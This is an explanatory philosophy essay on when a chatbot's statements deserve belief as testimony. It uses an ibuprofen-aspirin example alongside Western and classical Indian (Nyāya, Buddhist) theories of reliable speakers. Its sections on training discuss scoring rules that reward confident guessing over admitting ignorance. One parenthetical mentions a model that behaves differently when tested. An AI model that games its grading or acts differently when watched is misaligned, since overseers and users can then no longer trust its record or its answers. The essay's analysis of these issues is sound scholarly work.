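# When a Language Model's Statements Should Be Believed as Testimony

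## What is testimony, and why ask whether a model gives it?

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, and it is studied as a source of knowledge and justified belief. The term covers everyday statements as well as evidence in court. Parents give testimony when they tell a child her date of birth, and so does a stranger who gives directions. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony, and philosophers in India and Europe have long argued about when a hearer is right to rely on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, raise this question again because people now form beliefs from sentences that no person wrote.

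A man takes a low-dose aspirin every morning because he has had a heart attack. His knee hurts, and he asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen as well. The answer contains the sentence "Ibuprofen can weaken the protective effect of low-dose aspirin", and he believes it.

The US Food and Drug Administration supports the sentence, with some qualifications. Aspirin protects the heart by permanently disabling cyclooxygenase, an enzyme that helps blood platelets clump. The FDA's *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006) describes how ibuprofen temporarily occupies a nearby site on the same enzyme and keeps aspirin from binding properly. By the time the ibuprofen leaves, the body has cleared some of the aspirin. The interference occurs when someone takes 400 mg of ibuprofen in the eight hours before an immediate-release aspirin or within half an hour after it, and occasional use probably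 carries little risk. The evidence came from tests of platelets. No trial had then measured whether the combination leads to more heart attacks, so the word "protective" in the chatbot's sentence goes a step beyond what researchers had observed. We can still suppose that the sentence is true.

The man cannot run a platelet test at home, so he depends on what others tell him. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts, and increasingly on AI systems. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that among 3,488 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026, 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% used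 them for information about treatments. Many more people see AI-written text without looking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries at least sometimes. These figures measure exposure better than trust, because people can see a summary without believing it.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. The man's question to the chatbot is not an assertion, and the command "Take them eight hours apart" would not be one either. A speaker can also use a declarative clause without asserting it. Someone who says that if ibuprofen weakens aspirin, a pharmacist will know about it has left open whether ibuprofen weakens aspirin. Most philosophers hold that a speaker has to assert something to testify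 to it, but they disagree about whether asserting it is enough.

Warrant is whatever makes a hearer's belief well founded, whether or not the hearer can state it. If a pharmacist has confirmed this chatbot's answers a dozen times before, that record may warrant the man's belief. Some philosophers would also count the chatbot's accuracy about drugs as warrant, even if the man doesn't know about it. Writers often use "justification" to mean the same thing, though some reserve it for reasons the believer can give.

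A defeater is information that removes the warrant for a belief by showing that the belief is false or its source unreliable. A cardiologist who tells the man that the interaction is a myth gives him reason to think the belief false, while a news report that the chatbot confuses drug names gives him reason to distrust the source. Nick Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, distinguishes doubts that a hearer actually has (psychological defeaters) from doubts that he ought to have given his evidence (normative defeaters). If the man reads the news report and still doesn't doubt the chatbot, he loses his warrant anyway, because he ought to doubt it. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the newspaper retracts the story, he may rely on the chatbot again.

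Three terms from classical Indian philosophy recur in the debate. A *pramāṇa* is a source of knowledge, such as perception or inference, and by definition it yields only truth. *Śabda* is words as a source of knowledge. For the Nyāya school, a tradition of realist philosophers and logicians, this means the statement of an *āpta*, a reliable speaker who knows the matter and wants to convey it as it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* explains that, for Nyāya, a false statement only looks like testimony, much as an illusory snake only looks like something seen. An English speaker, by contrast, could still call the chatbot's sentence testimony if it had been false.

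### How a model comes to produce the sentence

A language model is a network of numerical weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. To generate an answer, such as the sentence about ibuprofen, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

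In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over human writing, often trillions of words, and adjust its weights to give the token that actually comes next a higher probability. This rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. The same rule applies to a cardiology review and a forum post by someone who thinks all painkillers are alike. Truth influences the weights only to the extent that people who write about a subject tend to get it right.

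Even a corpus free of falsehoods would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed this by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and sorting valid statements from errors. Any pretrained model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Now test the sorter on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and let err_sort be the share it misjudges. The model's own rate of error when it generates statements then satisfies

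err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that the four researchers argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays make the inequality concrete. For each person there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero, and a sorter that misjudges a tenth of birthday claims implies a model that gets nearly a fifth of them wrong when it generates them. A related result concerns facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to produce false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Such plausible falsehoods go by the name of hallucinations. The aspirin interaction is better placed than a birthday, since it has a known mechanism and many medical texts discuss it. An interaction that a single case report describes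 would be closer to the birthdays.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human rankings of its responses. The rankings reward the answers raters prefer, which are not always the true ones. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they prefer answers that agree with them. A rater with no medical training who compares two replies about ibuprofen can judge which is clearer much more easily than which has the pharmacology right.

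Training can reward truth more directly where developers can check answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them. For subjects without an automatic check, Marchal and colleagues describe training in which a second model grades answers against a list of criteria, which for the aspirin question might include the dose and the timing. Even when answers are checked, the scoring rule can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores better only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the prominent tests developers use to compare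 models give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Some newer training methods explicitly penalise hallucination, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

Many chatbots also retrieve documents. The system runs a search and adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model answers from both. If the search returns the FDA's paper, the man can follow a link and read about the eight hours. If it returns a supplement seller's page, the answer may repeat that page's mistakes, because search engines select for relevance and only partly for accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work, lists retrieval among the effective remedies but adds that confident falsehoods persist in the most advanced models.

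A model can be a source of knowledge even if it was trained to predict words. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "it merely predicts words" to "it cannot be a source of knowledge" the "redescription fallacy". This inference ignores the later training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system can do. Similarly, developers rewarded correct answers, but only measurement can establish how often this chatbot is right about drug interactions.

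### Three questions about one sentence

"Should he believe the chatbot?" combines three separate questions: whether the output is testimony, whether its source is reliable, and whether this hearer is entitled to believe it.

Whether the output is testimony depends on what testimony requires, and Leonard's main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, describes several rival accounts. For C. A. J. Coady, a speaker testifies when they have the relevant competence or credentials and offer a statement as evidence to people who need evidence on an open question. Peter Graham's account depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions, including the intention that the audience think the speaker competent. Both accounts easily fit a pharmacist, but it is much less clear that a chatbot offers or intends anything. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker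 testimony, which requires someone who reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. The chatbot's sentence might then be only hearer testimony, provided that producing it counts as an act of communication.

It is also unclear who the speaker would be. Robin Hill, a computer scientist and philosopher, raises the possibility in Communications of the ACM that it is all the people whose writing went into the model, and observes that an answer at least carries information about what many people say on a topic. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies, because it takes no responsibility for what it outputs. Whether a model can assert anything is a separate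 dispute. Whether there is a speaker matters to the man with the sore knee because it determines what kind of support he should look for. If a speaker has told him something, he may be able to rely on that speaker's knowledge and hold the speaker to account. Otherwise, he is like someone reading a gauge, and needs some reason to think that the gauge works.

Reliability is how often a source gets a given kind of question right, and we can study it without settling what the source is. Marchal and colleagues take this approach. They set aside the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs and favour the view that a system can produce justified outputs as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

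Entitlement concerns the hearer, and depends on what the man knows about the chatbot and whether he has a defeater. Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about whether he also needs positive evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Reductionists think that warrant from testimony comes wholly from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference, while anti-reductionists think testimony is a source of warrant in its own right.

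The answers can differ from each other even though the sentence stays the same and stays true. Suppose careful tests show that the chatbot is right about drug interactions 99 times in 100, and the man has read the results. The chatbot is reliable and he is entitled to his belief, but if testimony needs a speaker with intentions, he has not received any. Now suppose he hears the sentence from a neighbour who, as he knows, invents medical facts to put people off painkillers. She has asserted something, and on a broad account of testimony she has testified, but she is unreliable and he is not entitled to take her word for it.

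In another case, the chatbot is as accurate as before, but the man reads a credible report that it confuses drug names. The report is wrong because the journalist tested a different product. The chatbot is still reliable, but until the man learns of the mix-up, the report gives him a reason to doubt the answer (a defeater), and he should not believe it on the chatbot's word alone.

The hardest case reverses this one. The chatbot has an excellent record, which the man knows, but last night a faulty update left it pairing drugs with interactions almost at random. This morning it happens to produce the true sentence about ibuprofen. The man has the same reasons to believe it as he had yesterday, and no hint of trouble. Individualists about testimony hold that a hearer's justification depends only on the hearer, so they will say he is as justified as before. Anti-individualists hold that it depends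 partly on the speaker. Leonard illustrates the disagreement with two cases in which Wilma listens to Barney with equal care. In one, Barney speaks from knowledge, and in the other he tries to deceive her. Anti-individualists think her belief is better off in the first case, and by the same reasoning the man's belief was better off yesterday. On their view, we must ask whether the source is reliable before we can settle whether he is entitled to believe it. The classical Indian schools would deny that he knows about the interaction this morning, because they hold that knowledge has to arise in the right way and his belief is true only by luck.

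## What makes a speaker reliable in the Nyāya account?

In the Nyāya account, the man's belief about ibuprofen is knowledge only if it came from a genuine source, and when the source is words, whether it is genuine depends mostly on the speaker. The school's founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, dates from around the second century and lists four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, analogy and words. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, translates the definition of the fourth, sūtra 1.1.7, as "Testimony is the teaching of a trustworthy person". The Sanskrit for "trustworthy person" is *āpta*, meaning the reliable speaker. The sūtra leaves open what makes someone an āpta, and philosophers argued about it for the next thousand years.

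Vātsyāyana, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary in the fourth or fifth century, describes an āpta, or reliable speaker, as someone who knows the matter directly and speaks because he wants to convey it as he found it. He connects the word with *āpti*, "attainment", because the speaker has grasped the thing itself and acts on that basis. Later, when he defends the authority of the Veda, the scriptures that Nyāya accepts, he lists the conditions again and adds compassion towards living beings.

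*Śrīharṣa Miśra's critique of Trustworthiness* (Munsi, 2017) lists the faults that these conditions exclude, following Vācaspati Miśra, a commentator of the ninth or tenth century. Ignorance and mistaken beliefs rule out acquaintance. Selfishness, lack of compassion and a wish to mislead interfere with the desire to convey the truth. Vācaspati also requires effort, which a lazy speaker doesn't make, and the ability to speak properly, which a careless speaker lacks. A pharmacist might fail the man with the sore knee in any of these ways. She may never have heard of the interaction, or she may earn a commission on ibuprofen. She may know about the interaction and not bother to mention it, or say "ibuprofen" when she means "paracetamol".

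A speaker who wants to convey things as they are will tell the truth even without compassion, but compassion affects whether she speaks at all and what she chooses to mention. A pharmacist without it could answer truthfully that ibuprofen helps sore knees and say nothing more. According to notes in the *Nyaya-Bhasya*, an English translation of Vātsyāyana's commentary, Vācaspati took "teaching" in the sūtra to mean words uttered for the benefit of others. On that interpretation, the definition already includes some concern for the hearer.

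Still, an āpta need not be a good person. Vātsyāyana applies the definition alike to sages, his own countrymen and foreigners ("barbarians", in some translations). Vācaspati gives the example of a robber who has taken everything a traveller owns, but points out the right road when the traveller asks the way. The robber is reliable about the road because he has no motive to lie about it. The example fits badly with the longer list of conditions, which includes compassion. *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta* (Graheli 2017) names only two conditions, knowledge of the thing and the desire to describe it as it is, and holds that anyone who meets them is reliable, whatever their social or moral standing. Compassion may matter most in the context where Vātsyāyana introduces it. The traveller will soon find out whether the road is right, but ordinary people cannot check what the Veda teaches about heaven, so they depend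 much more on its author's goodwill. Medical advice falls between the two.

### Must the speaker have seen it?

Direct acquaintance is a demanding condition. Das observes that it seems to exclude a palaeontologist who has never encountered a dinosaur but has made many good inferences about them. According to Freschi (2017), in *There is only "Philosophy"*, it also excludes a chain of reporters, because only the first has experienced what they all describe. She suggests that the underlying worry may have been about memory, which every reporter in the chain relies on and which Nyāya does not count as a source of knowledge. A pharmacist who has read about the platelet tests but never run one is in the same position as the later reporters, so applying the condition strictly would leave the man with almost nobody to ask.

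The commentators gradually loosened the requirement of direct acquaintance. Sūtra 1.1.8 divides testimony into statements about things people perceive in this world and statements about things they do not, such as heaven, and Vātsyāyana defends both. Picascia (2023), in *Our epistemic dependence on others*, notes that Uddyotakara, in the sixth century, used this division to distinguish speakers who have perceived a thing from those who have inferred it. Vācaspati kept Vātsyāyana's words but reinterpreted them to mean that someone is "directly acquainted" with a thing if she has determined it through a firm source of knowledge. Under this reading, the palaeontologist qualifies, and so does a pharmacologist who has drawn sound conclusions from other people's data.

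Jayanta, a Nyāya philosopher of the late ninth century, denied that a reliable speaker must have perceived the thing they report. He also accepted speakers who had established it through "inference, etc." Graheli thinks the "etc." may even allow for chains of testimony.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first speaker in such a chain must still know the matter by some means other than testimony. Suppose a researcher measures how platelets respond to the two drugs, a textbook author reads her results, a pharmacist reads the textbook, and the man asks the pharmacist. If the researcher invented her data, nobody later in the chain gains knowledge from her, however honest they are.

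When nobody can say who started a chain of testimony, Vātsyāyana calls it *aitihya*, or rumour. According to the Encyclopedia, Nyāya philosophers presume that even rumour is true until they have a reason to doubt it. Vācaspati seems to have been stricter. According to a note in the *Nyaya-Bhasya*, he rejected mere hearsay and the word of people whose truthfulness nobody can properly infer. His example of such a person is the Buddha, so the criterion was also useful against rival schools.

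Much of a language model's training text is close to rumour. People on the web repeat what they have read elsewhere, and pretraining adjusts the weights without recording who first knew something. The man can follow the chain back to the platelet tests if the chatbot retrieves the FDA's paper, but not if it answers from its weights alone, even if the sentence ultimately goes back to excellent cardiologists. Vācaspati's looser condition does not settle whether an answer from the weights qualifies. We can easily ask a witness whether she was there, but asking whether a speaker has determined a matter by a firm source first requires a view about which sources are firm.

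### Why testimony is never false

As a pramāṇa, śabda produces only true awareness. Das traces this rule to the Nyāya idea of an instrument. A pramāṇa is the instrument that produces an event of knowing, and many Nyāya philosophers held that an instrument, in the strict sense, is a cause whose effect must follow immediately. Since one can only know what is true, a true awareness follows whenever a pramāṇa operates. If the resulting awareness is false, no pramāṇa was operating.

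Suppose an honest pharmacist correctly tells one customer that ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin, but misremembers a dose and tells another customer the wrong number. Only the first customer has received śabda. Graheli attributes to Jayanta the view that false statements are inappropriate uses of language.

A true statement can also fail to be śabda. In one of Das's examples, a man who believes there is no pot in the next room tries to deceive his hearer by saying that there is one. There is in fact a pot there, so the hearer, who believes him, forms a true belief. Das argues that the early Nyāya philosophers could not have called this belief knowledge, because the speaker neither knew about the pot nor wanted to convey the truth. Gaṅgeśa, in the fourteenth century, no longer thought the speaker's own knowledge mattered in this way, and on Das's interpretation he would have accepted the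 hearer's belief as knowledge. Some modern scholars read Gaṅgeśa differently.

The rule that a pramāṇa never errs protects testimony from the easy sceptical argument that lies show it cannot prove anything. Vātsyāyana answers a similar argument about inference. Someone sees a full river and infers that it has rained, but a dam has raised the water, so the sceptic concludes that inference cannot prove anything. Vātsyāyana replies that the fault lies with the person, not with inference, because a full river of that kind was never a sign of rain. By the same reasoning, a lie does not count against testimony, just as a mirage does not count against eyesight.

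The rule also helps to diagnose errors, because a false statement means that at least one of the conditions failed. If the pharmacist gives the wrong dose, she may not have known the right one, may have wanted to mislead her customer, or may have misspoken. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose, we can ask whether its training data lacked the right one or whether its training rewarded an answer that people liked better.

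The rule is much less useful to someone who is choosing whom to believe. The pharmacist's two customers heard the same confident voice, and neither could tell from it whether they were getting śabda or an imitation. They could classify her statement only after finding out whether it was true, and by then they would no longer need the classification. (Nyāya philosophers deny that a hearer must check the speaker first, while their Buddhist critics insist on it.)

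The rule also doesn't allow for degrees of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that reliability alone doesn't make a process a pramāṇa, since a reliable process can still sometimes fail. Suppose again that a chatbot gets 99 out of 100 questions about drug interactions right. At most 99 of its answers could be śabda, and the man can't tell from an answer whether it is the wrong one. The error rate is the most useful thing he could learn about the chatbot, but the concept of a pramāṇa doesn't take it into account.

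### Reliable about what?

Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century philosopher of the Advaita Vedānta school, argued that Nyāya could not define a reliable speaker (āpta). Munsi presents the argument as a series of definitions, each followed by an objection. If an āpta is someone who describes things as he has seen them, then a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver and says "This is silver" is an āpta. If we add that he must have seen the thing correctly, the definition still includes a man who recognises the shell but calls it silver. If we require him to describe it exactly as he correctly saw it, the definition includes a speaker who says that a lake is full of water and fire, because half of the sentence is right.

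Further revisions to the definition of an āpta, or reliable speaker, exclude too many people. If an āpta must report everything he has correctly seen, nobody qualifies, since no one who describes a piece of ground lists every object on it. If an āpta must say only what he knows to be so, even Yudhiṣṭhira, an epic hero famous for his truthfulness, is excluded, because he once announced the death of "Aśvatthāmā, the man or the elephant" when he knew it was the elephant.

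According to the last proposal, a speaker is reliable on a matter if he describes it just as he correctly knows it. Śrīharṣa objects that this ties reliability to a particular person and subject, which leaves no general rule about who is reliable.

Whether he is right depends on how broad a "matter" is. If it is a single statement, calling the speaker reliable means only that he got this one right in the right way, which tells us nothing about his next statement. If it is a whole field, such as drug interactions, the description is much more useful, and it agrees with Freschi's observation that a world expert on nuclear biology is not thereby an expert on science in general. But experts make mistakes within their own fields. If we call them reliable anyway, a reliable speaker can say something false, and the guarantee of truth can apply only to individual statements. The word āpta covers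 both how often a speaker is right in a field and whether this statement came from knowledge, and the man with the sore knee needs to keep the two apart.

### The sentence and the hearer

Even an ideal speaker cannot pass on knowledge with a garbled sentence. Picascia lists three conditions that an utterance has to meet. The first is syntactic expectancy (*ākāṅkṣā*), which requires the words to complete one another. "Ibuprofen can weaken" leaves the hearer waiting for an object. The second is semantic fitness (*yogyatā*), which requires the meanings of the words to be compatible. The stock example of a sentence that fails this condition is "The gardener is watering the plants with fire". It is grammatical, but nobody can water anything with fire, so a hearer can make sense of it only as a figure of speech. The third is proximity (*saṃnidhāna*), which requires the words to come close enough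 together for the hearer to connect them. If the pharmacist said "ibuprofen" and then "weakens aspirin" an hour later, the man would not hear them as a sentence.

Semantic fitness is the most controversial of the three. If it required the things mentioned to go together in reality, every false sentence would be unfit, and we could not understand a false sentence well enough to check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Gaṅgeśa avoided this problem by allowing false and doubtful statements to be fit. He defined fitness as the absence of any knowledge that would prevent the hearer from learning from the sentence, so whether a sentence is fit depends partly on what the hearer already knows.

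The hearer also has to know the language. He must recognise a well-formed sentence and combine the meanings of its words into one meaning, though he may do this without noticing. When a word is ambiguous, he also has to work out from the situation which meaning the speaker intends. For example, a request for *saindhava* could be a request for salt or for a horse, because the Sanskrit word can mean either.

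Language models almost always meet the conditions on the sentence. A false birthday is as grammatical as the true one, its words fit together just as well, and it appears on the screen just as clearly. These conditions can therefore help the man reject nonsense, but not tell a true answer about ibuprofen from a plausible false one. For that he has to consider the source, but the Nyāya conditions on a speaker assume that the speaker is a person. Freschi mentions talking computers and clocks as borderline cases. The table lists each condition with the question it raises about a model.

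| Condition | What it asks of a person | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | She has perceived the matter or determined it by a firm source. | Does the answer depend on accurate documents or checked results, or only on what people often write? |
| Desire to convey the truth | She says what she found, without distortion. | Does the model assert what other evidence shows it represents as true, even when users would prefer a different answer? |
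| Concern for the hearer | She speaks for the hearer's benefit. | Does the model mention what this user needs, such as the timing of the two drugs, even if he didn't ask? |
| Effort and ability to speak | She takes the trouble to answer and doesn't misspeak. | Does the model give the same answer when the system picks different tokens or the user rephrases the question? |
| Well-formed sentence | Her words complete one another, fit together and come close together. | What can fluency show, if the model's false answers are equally fluent? |
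| Hearer's command of the language | The hearer understands what she says. | Does the user understand a term such as "immediate-release" in the sense it has in the medical texts? |

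## Must the hearer first have evidence that the speaker is reliable?

The man with the sore knee can read the chatbot's sentence, but he can't tell whether its source meets the conditions that Nyāya sets for a speaker. Indian philosophers disagreed about whether he must find out before he can learn from it. According to Nyāya, a hearer gains knowledge if the speaker is in fact reliable and the hearer has no reason to doubt her. The sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Dignāga and Vaiśeṣika, a school of metaphysics closely related to Nyāya, held instead that people learn from words only by inference, so the hearer needs a premise about the speaker. Mīmāṃsā, a school devoted to interpreting the Veda, was divided on the question.

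### Testimony as an inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) sets out the Vaiśeṣika view as an inference that the hearer makes:

1. S says that p.
2. S is a reliable speaker.
3. What reliable speakers say is true.
4. So p is true.

How hard it is for the man to meet this requirement depends on what "reliable" means. In the strict Nyāya sense, a reliable speaker knows the matter and conveys it faithfully, so what they say will be true, and premise 3 is close to a definition. But premise 2 is then very hard to establish, since the man would have to know that the chatbot has this particular matter right. If "reliable" only means "usually right", a good record can support premise 2, but premise 3 is false as stated, and he can conclude only that the sentence is probably true.

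The Nyāya philosopher Gaṅgeśa attacks premise 1. To know that S says that p, a hearer must both hear the sounds and know that they mean p. Someone who knows no English could hear the sentence about ibuprofen and learn only that somebody had spoken. Gaṅgeśa concludes that inference cannot replace testimony, because words must produce understanding before the inference can start.

This reply works against the view that inference explains how people understand language, but it is less effective against the view that inference explains why they are right to believe what they understand. The man can understand the chatbot's sentence and still wonder whether it is true. A reductionist can therefore accept that premise 1 depends on skill with words and still insist that the step from "S says that p" to "p" needs premises 2 and 3.

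Nyāya could resist this requirement if understanding a statement already included believing it, but modern scholars disagree about whether Jayanta thought so. Graheli sides with Bimal Matilal, who held that Nyāya recognised no stage at which a hearer understands a statement without accepting it. John Taber thinks that Jayanta did distinguish grasping a statement's meaning from grasping that it is true. Jayanta himself argues from experience that words produce a definite awareness of how things are, not just an impression, which is a fair description of most conversations. But even if hearers believe at once, we can still ask what makes them right to do so.

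Jayanta also reports a broader Vaiśeṣika argument, which compares words with smoke. Someone who sees smoke on a hill infers an unseen fire because he has learned that smoke goes with fire. In the same way, someone who hears "cow" thinks of an animal that may be out of sight because he has learned that the word goes with the animal. Jayanta replies that a word and its object do not occur together as smoke and fire do. He quotes a saying of the Mīmāṃsā ritualists that people perceive the word in the mouth and the object on the ground. Jayanta locates the word in the ear instead, but on either view it is not where the cow is. People can also still say "Yudhiṣṭhira" long after the hero has died. And a competent listener understands a newly composed verse without having learned a connection between that verse and its meaning. Jayanta admits that people use inference when they first learn a language.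 His replies show that understanding a sentence differs from inferring something from a natural sign, but they apply equally to a liar's sentences, so they do not settle whether a hearer needs evidence about the speaker.

### From what hearers can check to what they cannot

Until the end of the fifth century, Buddhists in Dignāga's tradition generally accepted testimony as a source of knowledge alongside perception and inference. Dignāga made it a kind of inference. He considers an objection about heaven, which no ordinary hearer has perceived: how can a person who has only heard of heaven tell that anything corresponds to his idea of it? Dignāga answers that the statements of trustworthy people are equally reliable, but he doesn't say what they are equal to. Picascia follows Helmut Krasser's interpretation, that trustworthy people are as reliable about things hearers cannot check as about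 things hearers can check. The hearer verifies some of a speaker's statements, infers that the speaker is trustworthy, and extends that trust to the rest. In the same way, the man might look up a dozen of the chatbot's answers about drugs, find them all correct, and believe the next one without checking it.

Nyāya philosophers used a similar argument to defend the Veda. Sūtra 2.1.68, as translated in *When Is Medicine?* (Gurevitch 2023), bases the Veda's authority on that of its author, "in the same manner in which mantras and medicine are authoritative". Patients can observe that Āyurveda, the classical Indian system of medicine, works. The early commentators believed that people could also test mantras against snake poison. They held that the same seers had uttered the medical texts, the mantras and the Veda, and inferred that the seers were also right about *dharma* (religious duty), which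 ordinary people cannot perceive.

One objection is that a person can be reliable about one subject and not about another. A doctor who cures fevers may know nothing about heaven. According to the note *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* ("Nyāya philosophers on personal authorship"), Nyāya philosophers responded by treating reliability as close to omniscience. If only someone who knows everything could have composed the medical texts, then the success of their medicine is evidence that their author knows every other field too.

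Jayanta tried to show that medicine requires such an author. The effect of a drug depends on the dose, the other ingredients, the climate, the season and the patient, and nobody lives long enough to observe all the combinations. *Post-Classical Indian Traditions of Medical Debate and Argumentation* (Wujastyk 2009) translates some of his examples. Curds eaten in autumn give a fever to a person with too much bile, but in the rainy season they cure the fever of a person in a different condition. *Harītakī*, a fruit that physicians used as a purgative, fails to purge some patients. People can confirm parts of medicine by noting which treatments go with which recoveries, but Jayanta denied that anyone could found the whole science on partial confirmation. Otherwise, he thought, anybody might produce one. Since medicine works, he concluded that Caraka, who wrote its foundational text, must have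 perceived the powers of all substances directly.

Shah's *Indian Logic Part 03* summarises an exchange in which an opponent asks why Caraka could not simply have been very learned. Jayanta answers that no amount of learning from observation would have been enough. He also rejects the suggestion that medicine is a tradition without a beginning, because a tradition that never had a knowledgeable founder would be blind.

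The opponent's argument is stronger. Medicine mostly works, as Jayanta says, but many physicians could produce a text that reliable by each observing a little and correcting one another over generations. Jayanta also holds that partial confirmation cannot establish a science, and if so, it is hard to see how it could establish that the science's author knew everything.

Jayanta also changed the role of medicine in the argument. He held that Caraka, a human being, wrote the medical text and that God composed the Veda, so success in medicine could not directly show that the Veda's author was reliable. He used it only as an example of the general rule that texts by reliable authors are valid. The Mīmāṃsā philosophers, who believed that the Veda had no author, objected that no corroborating facts support inferring a trustworthy one. This objection damages Jayanta's argument more than those of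 his predecessors, who had claimed that the same seers were responsible for both the texts people could test and the one they could not. Once Jayanta gave up that claim, he had to prove separately that God exists and composed the Veda, and success in medicine no longer contributed much to his argument.

Without the appeal to omniscience, the strength of Dignāga's inference depends on how similar the unchecked statement is to those the hearer has checked. If a model has correctly answered twelve questions about common painkillers, that is good evidence that it will answer a thirteenth correctly, weaker evidence that it will be right about a drug interaction described in a single case report, and almost no evidence that it will be right about tax law.

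### Dharmakīrti's objections

In the seventh century, Dharmakīrti, Dignāga's most influential commentator, rejected the inference from a speaker's record. He agreed that some people are trustworthy but denied that a hearer can establish who they are.

Dharmakīrti argues that people speak truthfully or deceptively because of virtues and flaws in their minds, which nobody else can perceive. A hearer would have to infer these from what the speaker does and says, but people can act and speak as they choose, so a dishonest speaker can imitate an honest one. A pharmacist who earns a commission on ibuprofen can sound just as concerned as one who doesn't. Picascia notes that research in social psychology supports Dharmakīrti here, since people are bad at judging sincerity and competence from a speaker's manner. A chatbot's manner is even less informative, because developers can train a model to sound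 careful.

Dharmakīrti holds that the speaker's record does not help either. People who are trustworthy in some situations go wrong in others, so past truthfulness does not guarantee that the present statement is true. (A model that behaves differently when tested would be a modern example.) There is no necessary connection between someone's saying a thing and its being true. We can infer fire from smoke because smoke does not occur without fire, but statements are often false.

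In Freschi's reconstruction of the reductionist inference, the speaker utters p, so she wants to express p, and because she is reliable, p is the case. Dharmakīrti accepts the step from her words to her thought but not the step from her thought to the world. Unless the man checks the matter himself or infers it some other way, he learns from the pharmacist's statement only what she wants to convey. Dharmakīrti applied this conclusion to his own religion, holding that even Buddhist scripture is not a source of knowledge about matters no one can verify, and that Dignāga had treated it as one only because he had no alternative.

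Jayanta questioned even the inference from a speaker's words to her thought. Speech is caused by an intention to speak, so a hearer may infer that the speaker intends to say something. But to infer that she intends to say that ibuprofen weakens aspirin, he must already know what her words mean. Jayanta is right that a hearer who doesn't know the language cannot use the speaker's intention to discover what a sentence means. Dharmakīrti's main point still holds, however, because a hearer who understands the sentence may still be listening to a lie. With a chatbot, the inference from words to thought is doubtful for a different reason, because it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything.

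The strength of Dharmakīrti's argument depends on what counts as a good inference. If the evidence must exclude every possibility of error, a speaker's record can't show that the speaker is telling the truth now. But that standard also rules out much of what people know about the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Gaṅgeśa in which someone watches iron scratch hundreds of earthen materials, concludes that it scratches them all, and then comes across a diamond. Gaṅgeśa admits that observers can't generally rule out such a counterexample, but he holds that they still know many regularities, because knowledge does not require complete freedom from doubt.

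Dharmakīrti could reply that past behavior is a worse guide to speakers than to stones. A swindler may repay several small loans to win a lender's confidence before asking for a large one, whereas a diamond does not behave like clay in order to deceive an observer. A record therefore deserves less weight when the speaker has something to gain from building it up, but it is still evidence. If the pharmacist has answered a dozen questions correctly and had no reason to prepare a deception, her next answer is more likely to be right than a stranger's. The objections show that a record does not guarantee that a statement is true, but it can still support the statement. The participants argued mainly about knowledge, which a hearer either has or lacks, and this made it easy to overlook the weaker kind of support.

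### Knowledge before confirmation

Nyāya's main reply is that the hearer doesn't need the disputed inference. Uddyotakara says the definition of testimony describes what produces the hearer's knowledge, namely the words of a reliable person. It doesn't require the hearer to know that the speaker is reliable or that the statement is true. He is answering an opponent who finds the definition ambiguous between these two requirements and argues that testimony is not a separate source of knowledge on either reading. If the hearer must know that the speaker is reliable, he learns by inference from her reliability. If he must know that the statement is true, he learns by perceiving the thing for himself.

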